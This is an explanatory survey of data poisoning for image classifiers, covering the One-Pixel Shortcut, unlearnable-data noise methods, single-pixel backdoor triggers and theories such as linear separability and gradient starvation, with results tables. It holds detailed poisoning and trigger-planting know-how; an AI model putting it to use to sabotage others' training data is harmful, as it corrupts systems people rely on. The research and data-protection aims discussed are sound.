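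Suppose a class has only three pictures. One candidate changes the pixel by 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, which gives a mean of 2.0, a variance of about 0.027 and a score of 75. A second candidate changes it by 0.5, 2.9 and 2.9. Its mean is slightly higher, at 2.1, but its variance is 1.28, so its score is only 1.6. The first candidate scores higher because it changes every picture substantially, while the second changes one picture only slightly.

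Trying every possible colour would take too long, so the researchers allow only 0 or 1 for each colour value. This leaves eight colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 positions, so there are 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 candidates per class. The program scores every candidate and picks the one with the highest score. Altering CIFAR-10 this way took about 30 seconds, while the faint noise that Wu and colleagues used as a comparison took about half an hour.

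The score uses only the pictures of the class in question, so it doesn't account for whether the chosen colour is common at that position in other classes, and two classes can get the same pixel and colour. It can also favour a small, consistent change over a larger, more variable one. A candidate that changes the pixel by only 0.5, but with a variance of 0.001, scores 500 and would beat both candidates in the example. In practice, the changes were large. Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, found that the most altered colour value in a picture changed by 0.68 on average, out of a possible 1, compared with 0.03 for typical faint noise.

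Wu and colleagues write that the altered pictures look virtually the same as the originals, while Kim and Sandoval-Segura call the change noticeable. Both descriptions are fair. The overall change is smaller than for the standard faint noise (1.07 against 1.49, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes), but all of it falls on one pixel. People may miss a pure magenta dot when glancing at a thumbnail, but they will probably find it if they look for it.

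### How far accuracy fell

Wu and colleagues trained networks on altered pictures from CIFAR-10 and the first 100 classes of ImageNet, then tested them on unaltered ones. They cropped the ImageNet pictures to 224 by 224 pixels. CVT-7-4 and CCT-7-3×1 are compact vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a series of pieces and weigh how the pieces relate. The others in the table are convolutional networks, which pass small filters across the picture.

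| Network | Dataset | Clean accuracy after training on original pictures | Clean accuracy after training on one-pixel pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | CIFAR-10 | 70.27% | 22.19% |
| CVT-7-4 | CIFAR-10 | 87.46% | 18.21% |
| CCT-7-3×1 | CIFAR-10 | 88.98% | 17.95% |
| DenseNet-121 | CIFAR-10 | 94.10% | 11.45% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 94.01% | 15.56% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 96.08% | 12.76% |
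| ResNet-18 | ImageNet, 100 classes | 76.18% | 9.68% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 100 classes | 64.26% | 10.38% |
| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet, 100 classes | 75.14% | 11.48% |

All the CIFAR-10 networks reached very high accuracy on the training pictures within a few epochs, much sooner than on the originals. In the experiment by Alberti and colleagues, the training curves looked normal. The difference makes sense because their networks still had to learn nine of the ten classes from the objects, whereas a network trained on images with an altered pixel for every class can ignore the objects.

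Wu and colleagues conclude that the networks "do not generalize at all". This is nearly right for CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. On the ImageNet subset, however, all three networks scored about ten times the 1% that guessing would give. They had probably learned something about the pictures besides the pixel, such as typical colours or textures, but far too little to be useful.

Alberti and colleagues suspected, from rough trials on some ImageNet pictures, that their attack would need more altered pixels on larger pictures. Wu and colleagues needed to alter only one pixel out of 50,176 on ImageNet. But their method also differed from Alberti's in using stronger colours, a pixel position chosen by search, a cue for every class and 200 epochs of training, so their result doesn't show that a single blue value at a random location would work on large pictures.

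### Moving the pixel to another picture

Low clean accuracy shows only that a network has failed to learn the objects. To find out what the network learned instead, Wu and colleagues moved the alterations between pictures.

They first subtract each original picture from its altered version to isolate the perturbation. Then they shuffle the perturbations and add them to other pictures, so a photograph of a frog might get the perturbation from one of a truck. The label moves with the perturbation, so the correct answer for this frog is now "truck". A network that relies on the pixel will score well on the shuffled pictures, while one that recognises the object should score about 10%, because with ten equally large classes about one picture in ten gets a perturbation from its own class.

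They ran the test on the training pictures with three ResNet-18 networks, one trained on the original pictures, one on faint noise and one on the altered pixels:

| Test pictures | Trained on originals | Trained on faint noise | Trained on altered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.96% | 25.16% | 15.48% |
| With altered pixels | 99.52% | 25.07% | 99.97% |
| With shuffled pixels | 9.82% | 10.35% | 72.43% |
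| With shuffled faint noise | 9.97% | 48.97% | 10.15% |

The network trained on altered pixels gave the pixel's label to 72.43% of the shuffled pictures. In a tenth of the shuffled pictures, the pixel and the object belong to the same class, so a matching answer could have come from the object. Even if the network got all of those right, it must have followed the pixel in about 69% of the others. The network trained on faint noise followed the shuffled noise less often, 48.97% of the time.

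The first column is a control. A network trained on the originals lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy when Wu and colleagues added the pixels, so the alteration leaves the intended signal intact. The other network didn't learn the objects even though they were still present in its training images.

The true reliance on the pixel may be higher than 72.43%, because shuffling doesn't reproduce the cue exactly. If a class's pixel is white and the original pixel was dark grey, the perturbation is a large increase in brightness. Adding this increase to a black pixel gives light grey instead of white. The network then has to recognise a colour that was never a cue during training.

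In a related test, Kim and Sandoval-Segura trained a ResNet-18 on the one-pixel version of CIFAR-10, then added class pixels to pictures it had not seen in training. When each picture got the pixel of its own class, the network classified 86.33% correctly. Accuracy fell to 0.86% with the pixel of the next class in the list, and to 12.41% with a random class's pixel. The objects were the same in the first two cases, so the drop from 86.33% to 0.86% came from changing the pixel.

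### Position, colour and number of pixels

Each class's cue combines a position and a colour, and Wu and colleagues tested fixing only one of them. In one version, they kept the best position for each class but gave the pixel a random colour in every picture. In the other, they fixed a colour for each class and altered whichever pixel in the picture differed most from it. They also compared the positions and colours found by their search with ones they picked at random for each class and kept fixed.

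| How the pixel is chosen for each class | Clean accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| No altered pixel | 94.01% |
| Fixed colour, varying position | 85.34% |
| Random position and colour, the same for the whole class | 50.67% (average of 10 runs) |
| Best position, random colour in each picture | 46.22% |
| Best position and colour | 15.56% |

Position mattered more than colour. When only the colour was fixed, the network had to find one red or white pixel anywhere in the picture, and ordinary photographs contain plenty of those, so it mostly learned the objects instead. When only the position was fixed, the network could still learn to associate an unusual pixel at a certain spot with a certain class, and it lost about half its accuracy.

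Convolutional networks pick up information about position, which may seem odd because they apply the same filters everywhere in the picture and so ought to be better at detecting a colour than at locating it. Alberti and colleagues cite earlier studies in which an object's location significantly affected a network's confidence. The networks can also tolerate some imprecision in position. In Wu and colleagues' standard training, the program randomly cropped and mirrored the pictures, so even the "fixed" pixel moved between epochs.

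The random choices had a standard deviation of 11.29 percentage points over the ten runs. The searched pixel's 15.56% is slightly more than three standard deviations below their average, so the search clearly helped. The spread also supports the worry that the choice of location could have considerably shifted each network's results in the 2018 experiment.

The search doesn't need the whole dataset. When the researchers chose the pixels using only 1% of CIFAR-10 and then altered all the training pictures, clean accuracy was 32.87%. Someone protecting a growing collection can therefore choose the pixels early and apply them to later pictures. This gives weaker protection than a full search, but far stronger protection than randomly chosen pixels give on average.

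Adding more pixels per picture brought accuracy down further, though not steadily:

| Altered pixels per picture | Clean accuracy of ResNet-18 under standard training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94.01% |
| 1 | 15.56% |
| 2 | 15.24% |
| 3 | 9.74% |
| 4 | 9.71% |

Adding a second pixel made almost no difference, and three were enough to reduce the network's accuracy to chance. One pixel therefore causes most of the accuracy loss under standard training. Additional pixels are more useful against training methods that weaken the cue by cutting out or distorting parts of the picture, but they are easier to see.

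### One class or all of them

The two experiments differ in almost every choice an attacker can make:

| | Alberti and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classes altered | One | All |
| Share of CIFAR-10 training pictures altered | 10% | 100% |
| Values changed in each picture | One (blue) | Up to three (red, green, blue) |
| Position | Random | Highest score out of 8,192 candidates |
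| Intended result | A trigger for one class | Failure on all ordinary pictures |
| Main measurement | Errors on another class with the pixel | Clean accuracy over all classes |

When only the airplane class is altered, the network still has to distinguish automobiles, frogs and ships by their appearance, because those pictures lack the pixel. The pixel at least partly replaces the intended signal for airplanes, and adding it to a picture from any of the other nine classes can trigger the airplane label. An attacker could use such a network as long as its owner does not notice that it has trouble recognizing airplanes without the pixel.

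To hide that problem, the attacker could mark only some of the airplanes, so that the network still has to learn what the others look like. Alberti and colleagues expected that their method could be extended to keep class A recognisable and suggested altering half of its pictures, but they tested neither idea.

When every class has its own altered pixel, the network can classify the training images without learning to recognize any object. An ordinary photograph contains none of these ten cues, and the network has learned little else, so its accuracy falls close to chance. Kim and Sandoval-Segura showed in their test that the pixels still work as triggers, one for each class. They would be of little use to a saboteur, though, because the network misclassifies five out of six ordinary pictures.

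Together, the studies of the all-class method report low accuracy on clean images and predictions that change with the pixel, so the pixel has largely replaced the intended signal. For the 2018 networks, the only possible evidence of this replacement is their errors on unaltered airplanes.

### How later work treats the single pixel

One-Pixel Shortcut was an established example by the time of the 2026 surveys. Wu and colleagues presented it as a talk at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations. Zhang and colleagues place it among the "shortcut" protections, which an owner can create without first training a network and which don't depend on the design of the scraper's network. They say it raises the chosen pixels to their maximum values, but the search can also pick black, or a colour with one or two values at zero. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* uses the method as evidence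 that a shortcut can be confined to an extremely small part of a picture.

Newer experiments on unlearnable data often focus on other protections. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, cite the one-pixel result but test their countermeasure on six other methods. The omission is understandable because Wu and colleagues had already found that some common ways of varying the training images restore much of the lost accuracy, although adversarial training does not.

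It is also unclear whether one pixel can mislead a network that has already learned to recognise animals and vehicles. The main results of both central experiments come from networks trained from random parameters, but developers now often start from a pretrained network. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on six existing kinds of unlearnable CIFAR-10 data. Its clean accuracy ranged from 23% to 83%, compared with 84% after fine-tuning on the original pictures. Their main comparison doesn't include One-Pixel Shortcut, but Wu and colleagues reported that a ResNet-18 pretrained on clean CIFAR-10 generalised badly after they fine-tuned it on the one-pixel version. That suggests the pixel can override earlier learning, but it is a single case, and the wide range in the newer results makes it hard to predict what would happen with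 other pretrained networks.

Backdoor research still uses single pixels, but usually with changed labels. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) tested methods for finding backdoors in trained networks against several attacks, including one with a one-pixel trigger. They shifted one fixed pixel by 75 out of 255 in CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign images, and used four pixels for the larger TinyImageNet images. The changed labels put more pressure on a network to use the pixel than the correct labels in Alberti and colleagues' experiment did.

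## Faint patterns spread over the whole image

Most unlearnable datasets change every pixel instead of just one, but by too little for a person to see. The usual limit is 8/255, which means each colour value, a whole number from 0 to 255, can rise or fall by at most 8.

A faint pattern spread over the whole image can be as large overall as a change to a single pixel. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture change by 8/255, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1, the square root of the summed squared changes is 1.74. Turning one black pixel white gives 1.73. But the faint pattern can have a much larger effect on a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture. If the network gives every colour value a weight of +1 or −1, to match the direction in which the pattern changes that value, the pattern adds 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, to the total, while the white pixel adds at most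 3.

Class-wise noise adds the same pattern to every picture of a class, so it works like a one-pixel cue spread over many pixels. Averaging all the pictures of a class can expose that pattern. Sample-wise noise is harder to find because each picture gets its own pattern. It is also harder to explain why sample-wise noise works, since it isn't obvious what the different patterns in a class have in common.

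### Noise that lowers the training loss

For a deep network, nobody can exactly solve the availability attacker's problem of maximising the loss on clean test pictures, because judging a single set of perturbations means training a whole network on them. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, replaced it with an easier problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

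The inner minimization keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ fixed and finds, for each picture $x_i$, the perturbation $\delta_i$ that lowers the picture's loss the most without changing any colour value by more than 8/255. The outer minimization adjusts $\theta$ to lower the same loss, averaged over all $n$ pictures. The clean test pictures no longer appear in the problem.

A network learns from its errors, so if this error-minimising noise brings a picture's loss close to zero, training has almost nothing left to correct. To compute the noise, the researchers alternate between training a ResNet-18 for a few steps on the perturbed pictures and adjusting the noise, until the network makes hardly any errors. Each adjustment moves every colour value slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss, and clips any change that exceeds the limit.

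A new ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 classified 94.77% of the clean test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 19.93% when the model was trained on images with sample-wise noise, and to 16.42% with class-wise noise. On 100 ImageNet classes, class-wise noise reduced accuracy from 76.52% to 2.70%.

Huang and colleagues also tried random noise of the same size. Sample-wise random noise did no harm. Class-wise random noise prevented useful learning from about the 15th epoch, although a developer could avoid most of the damage by stopping there. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023), Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues found that class-wise random noise left a fully trained ResNet-18 with 10.03% accuracy, which is chance. Random noise can therefore work when a whole class shares one pattern, while optimising the noise is useful when every picture has a different pattern.

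### Noise that carries features of another class

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, instead used noise that *raises* the loss. They computed adversarial examples for a network already trained on clean pictures. For example, faint noise might make this network classify a dog picture as "cat". The altered picture keeps its correct label, "dog", and goes into the training set of a new network.

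This error-maximising noise can push clean accuracy below chance. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with this noise reached only 6.25%. A network can score that low only if it makes systematic mistakes. If images labelled "dog" always carry noise with cat-like features, the network learns to associate those features with "dog" and then labels a real cat "dog".

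Fowl and colleagues supported this explanation by relabelling each adversarial example with the class that its noise imitates. The relabelled pictures became useful training data for recognising ordinary images. The planted cue therefore overlaps with features that the network could properly use, unlike a coloured pixel in the corner.

Huang and colleagues had concluded that sample-wise error-maximising noise does not work. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) attribute the disagreement between Huang's group and Fowl's group to the amount of computation. Huang's group refined each perturbation in 20 steps, while Fowl's group used 250.

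Once a protection reduces a network's accuracy to chance, lowering it further does not necessarily make the protection better. A network that consistently labels cats as dogs has still learned to tell them apart. Liu and colleagues therefore aim for random guessing, while other researchers aim for the lowest possible accuracy.

### Patterns made without a network

Both kinds of noise require hours of computation on a large dataset. Yu and colleagues found a way to produce synthetic patterns in under three seconds, even for their ImageNet subset:

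1. Assign each class a random corner of a high-dimensional cube.
2. For each picture, draw a random point near its class's corner, and arrange the coordinates as a coarse grid. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the grid is 5 by 5.
3. Enlarge every cell to a block of 8 by 8 pixels and crop the result to the size of the picture.
4. Scale the pattern down to a typical change of 6/255 per colour value and add it to the picture.

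The program never looks at the photographs. It needs only their size and labels.

*Autoregressive* patterns can also be made without a network or the pictures. In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022), a fixed rule computes each value of the pattern from nearby values. Each class has its own rule, but the starting values are random, so two patterns in the same class can look different. An owner can reuse the rules for other datasets and picture sizes.

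A third method blurs the pictures with a different random filter for each class. This does serious damage only if the network can use the type of blur as a cue to the class. According to *CUDA* (2023), blurring without a link to the class lowers accuracy by only about four percentage points.

Class-specific blurring is a good example of a class-wide cue but not of an invisible one, because the blur is hardly faint. Kim and Sandoval-Segura found that it changed images at least 3.8 times as much overall as the other unlearnable datasets they compared, and that classifiers can still generalise from the blurred data. Liu and colleagues put the average change at about 22/255 per pixel. When they clipped the change to 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained on the clipped data reached 87.45% accuracy on clean images, compared with 24.74% for the full blur and 91.45% for the original images.

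### What the patterns have in common

Yu and colleagues asked why such different poisoning methods all work. They separated the perturbations from the images, gave each one its image's label, and trained a linear model to classify them. A linear model computes a score for each class by multiplying every colour value by a weight and adding up the results, then picks the class with the highest score.

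| Perturbation | Linear model's training accuracy on the perturbations | Clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on the altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% (on the clean pictures themselves) | 94.69% |
| DeepConfuse | 100% | 28.77% |
| NTGA | 100% | 33.29% |
| Error-minimising noise | 100% | 19.93% |
| Error-maximising noise | 91.5% or 100%, depending on the version | 6.25% |

Two earlier methods, DeepConfuse and NTGA, approximate the attacker's original problem directly. In this comparison, they did less damage than either kind of noise that avoids that problem.

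Examples are *linearly separable* when a linear model can classify them all correctly. The clean pictures serve as a control. The model classified only half of them correctly, so it can't have reached near-perfect scores on the perturbations by memorising 50,000 arbitrary inputs. Perturbations of the same class must share something that a weighted sum can detect.

A linear model could predict the label of every sample-wise error-minimising perturbation, so this noise was a cue, although each picture had its own version of it. Huang and colleagues had thought that the noise had no explicit correlation with the label and worked because low-loss pictures have little influence on training.

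Yu and colleagues tested whether the linear model could fit the noise only because the networks that produce it usually contain a component called ReLU, which makes them piecewise linear. They replaced ReLU with a smooth curve and computed new noise. The linear model still fitted 92.7% to 100% of it.

For class-wise noise, separability follows from simple algebra. If class $k$ has the pattern $\delta_k$, give a perturbation $\delta$ the score

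$$s_k(\delta) = \delta_k \cdot \delta - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta_k\|^2$$

This score is a weighted sum of the values in $\delta$ plus a constant, and it is highest for the class whose pattern is closest to $\delta$. The rule therefore makes no mistakes as long as no two classes share a pattern.

### Is separability sufficient?

Successful patterns could all be separable without separability being the reason they succeed. The synthetic patterns test this possibility because Yu and colleagues designed them to be separable, with no other connection to the pictures or to a network. These patterns still reduced clean accuracy from 94.69% to 13.54% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and from 79.7% to 11.0% on the ImageNet subset.

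Yu and colleagues conclude that linear separability is sufficient, but another of their experiments contradicts this. When they generated separable patterns at full resolution, without enlarging the cells into blocks, the network's clean accuracy stayed high under standard training.

They suggest that the blocks help because they give neighbouring pixels similar values, as in natural images. A more concrete reason is that standard training crops images at random, which shifts the pattern by a few pixels. After the shift, 8-by-8 blocks still largely overlap with their old positions, but a pattern that varies from pixel to pixel no longer lines up. A separable pattern therefore works only if it is still a usable cue after the developer's normal processing.

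### Is separability necessary?

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the linear test on eleven unlearnable versions of CIFAR-10. In ten of them, the perturbations were almost perfectly linearly separable. On the autoregressive patterns, the linear model reached only 39.58% accuracy, compared with 53.88% on clean images. A ResNet-18 trained on the autoregressive data still had a clean test accuracy of only 13.77%, so perturbations don't have to be linearly separable to make a dataset unlearnable.

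Some patterns are easy for a network to classify but impossible for a linear model. In a toy example, each pattern has two values. In class A, the values have opposite signs, giving (8, −8) and (−8, 8). In class B, they are equal, giving (8, 8) and (−8, −8). No weighted sum of the two values can separate the classes. But a filter that adds neighbouring values gives 0 for both patterns in A, and 16 or −16 for those in B. A network that applies this filter and checks whether the result is far from zero classifies every pattern correctly.

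Convolutional networks consist largely of such filters. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that a two-layer convolutional network can separate the autoregressive patterns, and they suggest that effective perturbations are better described as "simple" than as "linearly separable". They suspect that most optimised noise is linearly separable because optimisation finds such patterns easily.

This weakens the linear account but doesn't refute it. The cue still has to be easy to learn, though which cues are easy depends on the network.

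### Making the cue with a linear classifier

If a linear cue is enough, then a deep network should not be needed to make one. Liu and colleagues tested this in January 2026. They train a linear classifier $f_{\text{lin}}$ on the clean pictures, then look for perturbations that minimise

$$\lambda\, L_{\text{CE}}\big(f_{\text{lin}}(\delta),\, y\big) + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{KL}}\big(f_{\text{lin}}(x-\delta),\, u\big)$$

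The first term is small when the classifier can predict the label $y$ from the perturbation $\delta$ alone. The second is small when the classifier gives every class nearly the same probability after $\delta$ is subtracted from the picture; $u$ is the uniform distribution over classes. The researchers set $\lambda$, which balances the two terms, to 0.9. The final training picture is $x-\delta$, with no colour value changed by more than 8/255.

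Subtracting a pattern that is evidence for "dog" lowers the linear classifier's score for that class. The method is therefore close to computing error-maximising noise against a linear classifier, although its designers present it as a way to create a shortcut.

Generating the patterns took about 41 seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with 27 minutes for error-minimising noise and 11 hours for error-maximising noise. A ResNet-18 trained on the result had 12.77% accuracy on clean images, down from 92.11%. On the ImageNet subset, accuracy fell from 66.00% to 2.26%. The other four network designs also failed on all four datasets. The best score was 28.48%, for a MobileNet-V2 on house numbers.

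The most informative experiment drops one term at a time. Clean accuracy was 13.12% with only the shortcut term and 90.71% with only the term that hides the image's own class from the linear classifier. So the network fails because it has a shortcut to follow. Hiding the part of the real signal that a linear model can use makes almost no difference by itself.

Liu and colleagues also added randomly chosen perturbations from the training set to clean test images. The network predicted the perturbation's label in 96.36% of cases, whatever the image showed.

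They also claim that all unlearnable data make deep networks behave more like linear models. Nobody can measure this directly, so they use a proxy, which is how much accuracy a network loses when every pixel of a test picture is shifted by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. This attack works best on functions that are close to linear. They compared networks trained on half clean and half perturbed data with networks trained on the clean half only. With a step of 1/255, the networks trained on perturbed data lost 9.6 to 25.4 percentage points more accuracy than the others, across all eight methods tested.

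The results are strikingly consistent, but the test is a weak proxy for linearity, because a network that has learned to rely on faint patterns will be sensitive to faint changes whether or not it has become more linear. Autoregressive patterns had the second-largest effect, 25.15 points, even though they are the known exception to linear separability. Either a cue that isn't linear can make a network more linear, or the test measures something else. The construction itself is better evidence for the linear account than the claim that networks become more linear.

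### How much the features reveal about the clean picture

In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) object that the linear account cannot explain why deep networks lose the most accuracy. Linear classifiers trained on unlearnable CIFAR-10 images still reach over 30% accuracy on clean images, while deep networks can fall to 10%.

The objection has some force, although a linear classifier reaches only about 40% accuracy even with clean training data, so its accuracy has little room to fall. Yu and colleagues also measured the perturbations separately from the pictures, but networks train on the perturbed pictures, which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out are no longer linearly separable. A deep network may be better than a linear classifier at picking out the cue from these pictures.

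Zhu and colleagues propose a different measure, based on a network's *features*, the numbers it computes just before the final classification. They compare the features $Z$ of a clean picture with the features $Z'$ of its perturbed version, using mutual information:

$$I(Z, Z') = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(z, z')}{p(z)\,p(z')}\right]$$

Here $p(z,z')$ is the probability density of finding the two sets of features together, and $p(z)\,p(z')$ is what that density would be if the sets were independent. If they are independent, the fraction is 1 and the mutual information is 0. The more strongly the two sets depend on each other, the higher the mutual information.

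The table shows clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for four network designs, followed by the estimated mutual information in ResNet-18. MI-UE is the researchers' own method.

| Training pictures | Two-layer, fully connected | LeNet-5 | ResNet-18 | ViT-B | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 56.15% | 80.68% | 94.45% | 90.92% | 0.712 |
| Error-minimising | 32.50% | 26.30% | 24.17% | 27.35% | 0.640 |
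| Error-maximising | 55.78% | 31.38% | 11.21% | 24.21% | 0.587 |
| Autoregressive | 56.75% | 73.33% | 17.41% | 24.16% | 0.562 |
| MI-UE | 17.82% | 10.80% | 9.95% | 15.51% | 0.497 |

Autoregressive patterns did no damage to the two-layer network. This fits the toy example, because that network has no convolutional filters and so cannot easily detect relations between neighbouring pixels. Error-maximising noise hardly affected it either. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to depth. In a linear network the features are the pixels themselves, which a faint perturbation barely changes, while a deep network amplifies the change from layer to layer.

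Among the perturbations compared on ResNet-18, those that caused a larger loss of mutual information also tended to cause a larger loss of accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.78. There were only ten perturbations, and two of them, random noise and MI-UE, sit at the extremes. Without those two, the correlation for the eight existing methods drops to 0.57.

Low mutual information may also be an effect of the shortcut rather than a cause. If a network classifies perturbed pictures by the cue, the features it extracts will mostly reflect the cue and carry little information about the clean pictures. However, Zhu and colleagues have some evidence from intervention that low mutual information plays a causal role. When they added a penalty on mutual information to the design of error-minimising noise, mutual information fell from 0.640 to 0.534 and clean accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%.

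MI-UE is based on a theorem that, under certain assumptions, an upper bound on the mutual information falls as the perturbed features within a class become less spread out. It therefore uses noise that makes features of the same class point in nearly the same direction and keeps different classes apart. Models trained on the perturbed data had test accuracy at chance level on CIFAR-10 and close to it on CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset.

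But pulling the features of a class together also gives the class a common signature inside the network. The two accounts could be reconciled if the cue must be simple in terms of the features a network can easily compute. A weighted sum of pixels is enough to detect separable patterns, while autoregressive patterns first need suitable filters. This explanation fits the results for both kinds of pattern, but nobody has yet shown that it can predict which new patterns will work.

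The researchers also disagree about whether error-maximising noise is linearly separable. Zhu and colleagues class it as poorly separable, while Yu and colleagues and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found it almost or completely separable. The difference may arise because Zhu and colleagues examined perturbed pictures as well as the perturbations alone.

### Other networks and larger pictures

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues sorted the methods into three groups by how they make the noise. Error-based methods use a network's loss, distribution-based methods create patterns without gradients, and representation-based methods such as MI-UE work on a network's features. The grouping doesn't explain why the noise works, and it places the linear-classifier method of Liu and colleagues among the error-based ones.

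Zhang and colleagues' experiments are a reason to be cautious about general explanations. On CIFAR-10, error-maximising noise reduced a small vision transformer's accuracy from 77.57% to 35.13%, but left a ResNet-18 with only 9.10%. On 100 ImageNet classes, class-wise error-minimising noise reduced ResNet-18's accuracy only from 63.42% to 47.26%, whereas Huang and colleagues had reported 2.70% for the same kind of noise and the same model. Zhang and colleagues picked their classes at random and used a fifth of the images, but neither choice obviously explains the gap. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* finds that evidence for protections of this kind is scarce outside controlled benchmarks.

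Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on classes in which 90% of the pictures were perturbed and 10% were clean, then used machine unlearning to remove what a network had learned from the clean ones. This usually also reduced accuracy on the perturbed pictures of that class when the perturbation was faint error-minimising noise, but accuracy on them stayed high when it was a single pixel. They infer that faint noise overlaps with the features that distinguish the classes, while the pixel is more independent of them.

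Small changes to the weights of a trained network could also restore much of its clean accuracy, especially on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The low test scores therefore do not prove that the network learned nothing about the objects.

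## Why training settles on the cue, and what happens to the real features

Several rules can fit a poisoned training set, but networks trained on it tend to learn one that relies mostly on the cue. One reason is that the cue often predicts the label better than the real features do in the altered pictures. Another is that training corrects large errors strongly and small ones hardly at all.

### How early success slows later learning

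Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The program starts from random parameters and repeatedly moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With two classes, let $s$ be the network's score in favour of the labelled class, and $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ the probability it assigns to that class. The cross-entropy loss is $L = -\log p$, and its slope is

$$\frac{dL}{ds} = -(1-p)$$

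The correction from each picture is therefore proportional to $1-p$, the probability the network still gives to the wrong class. In an untrained network, $p$ is about 0.5. Once the score reaches 5, $p$ is 0.993 and the correction is about 1/75 of its original size.

With a consistent cue in the pictures, training then goes roughly like this:

1. At the start, the network is unsure about every picture, so every picture produces a strong correction.
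2. The cue looks the same throughout a class, so the corrections that concern it add up. Animals differ in pose, colour and size, so the corrections that concern them partly cancel out.
3. The cue soon gives almost every training picture a high score, and $1-p$ drops towards zero.
4. That factor scales the corrections to all the parameters, including those that could have learned to detect the animal. These still move, but very slowly.

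A linear model with two inputs shows the size of the effect. Suppose the object feature is +1 in every picture of class A and −1 in every picture of class B, while the cue is +3 and −3. Both weights start at zero. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the value of its feature, so the cue's weight is always three times the object's, and the cue contributes nine times as much to the score. When the score for a class A picture reaches 5, the cue contributes 4.5 and the object 0.5, whereas the object would have to contribute all 5 if there were no cue.

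Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They considered a class in which every picture has one feature and only a fraction $\lambda$ also has a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class. If training stops once the network is at least $1-\delta$ sure of every picture in the class, its confidence in a picture with only the second feature is at most

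$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda \log\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\right)}}$$

For $\lambda = 0.1$ and a required confidence of 99.99%, the limit is 72%, even though the second feature perfectly predicts the class.

They also planted a cue by brightening all the dogs and darkening all the cats in a collection of photographs, then trained a network on the result. It classified 100% of the test pictures correctly when these had the same alteration, but only 43.2% of the untouched ones. They explain this by how often each feature occurs. Every dog picture contains a dog, but they argue that a network recognises an animal from many smaller features, such as whiskers, and each of these is much less common than the change in brightness.

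Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned the idea into a definition. Let $s_1$ be the strength of one feature and $z_2^*$ the trained network's response to another. The first feature starves the second if

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

Making the stronger of two features even stronger leaves the network less responsive to the weaker one, when learning one feature affects how the network learns the other. This has been proved for extremely wide networks with two classes and two features.

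In a small experiment, researchers shifted the training points just enough to open a narrow gap between the classes along one axis. A network that had used both axes then used only that one. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not make it use the other axis again.

### When the best classifier fails too

In starvation, a network learns too little about the object. But a classifier can fail on ordinary pictures even when it makes the best possible use of both the object and the cue in the poisoned data.

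Take two equally large classes and two features that vary independently within each class, following a normal distribution:

| Feature | Average in class A | Average in class B | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| Cue | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The best rule weights each feature by the difference between its averages divided by its variance, which gives 2/1 = 2 for the object and 1/0.01 = 100 for the cue. Measured from the midpoint between the classes, the score is

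$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{object} + 100 \times (\text{cue} - 0.5)$$

A positive score means A. A typical training picture of class A scores 2 + 50 = 52. An ordinary picture of class A has no cue, so it scores 2 − 50 = −48, and the classifier labels it B. The classifier also labels ordinary pictures of class B as B, so clean accuracy is 50%. The object feature alone would have given 84%.

The object would have a weight of 2 even without the cue, so this is not gradient starvation. The classifier fails because the absence of the cue is strong evidence for B in the training data.

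If the cue is instead coded as +1 for class A and −1 for class B, with the same variance, its weight becomes 200 and the score is 2 × object + 200 × cue. When every ordinary picture has a cue value of exactly 0, the second term disappears, so the object decides the class and accuracy returns to 84%. If the value varies around 0 with a variance of 0.01, the second term typically adds or subtracts about 20, which far outweighs the object's contribution, and accuracy is about 54%. But the errors then fall on both classes, whereas with the first coding the classifier misclassifies nearly all of A.

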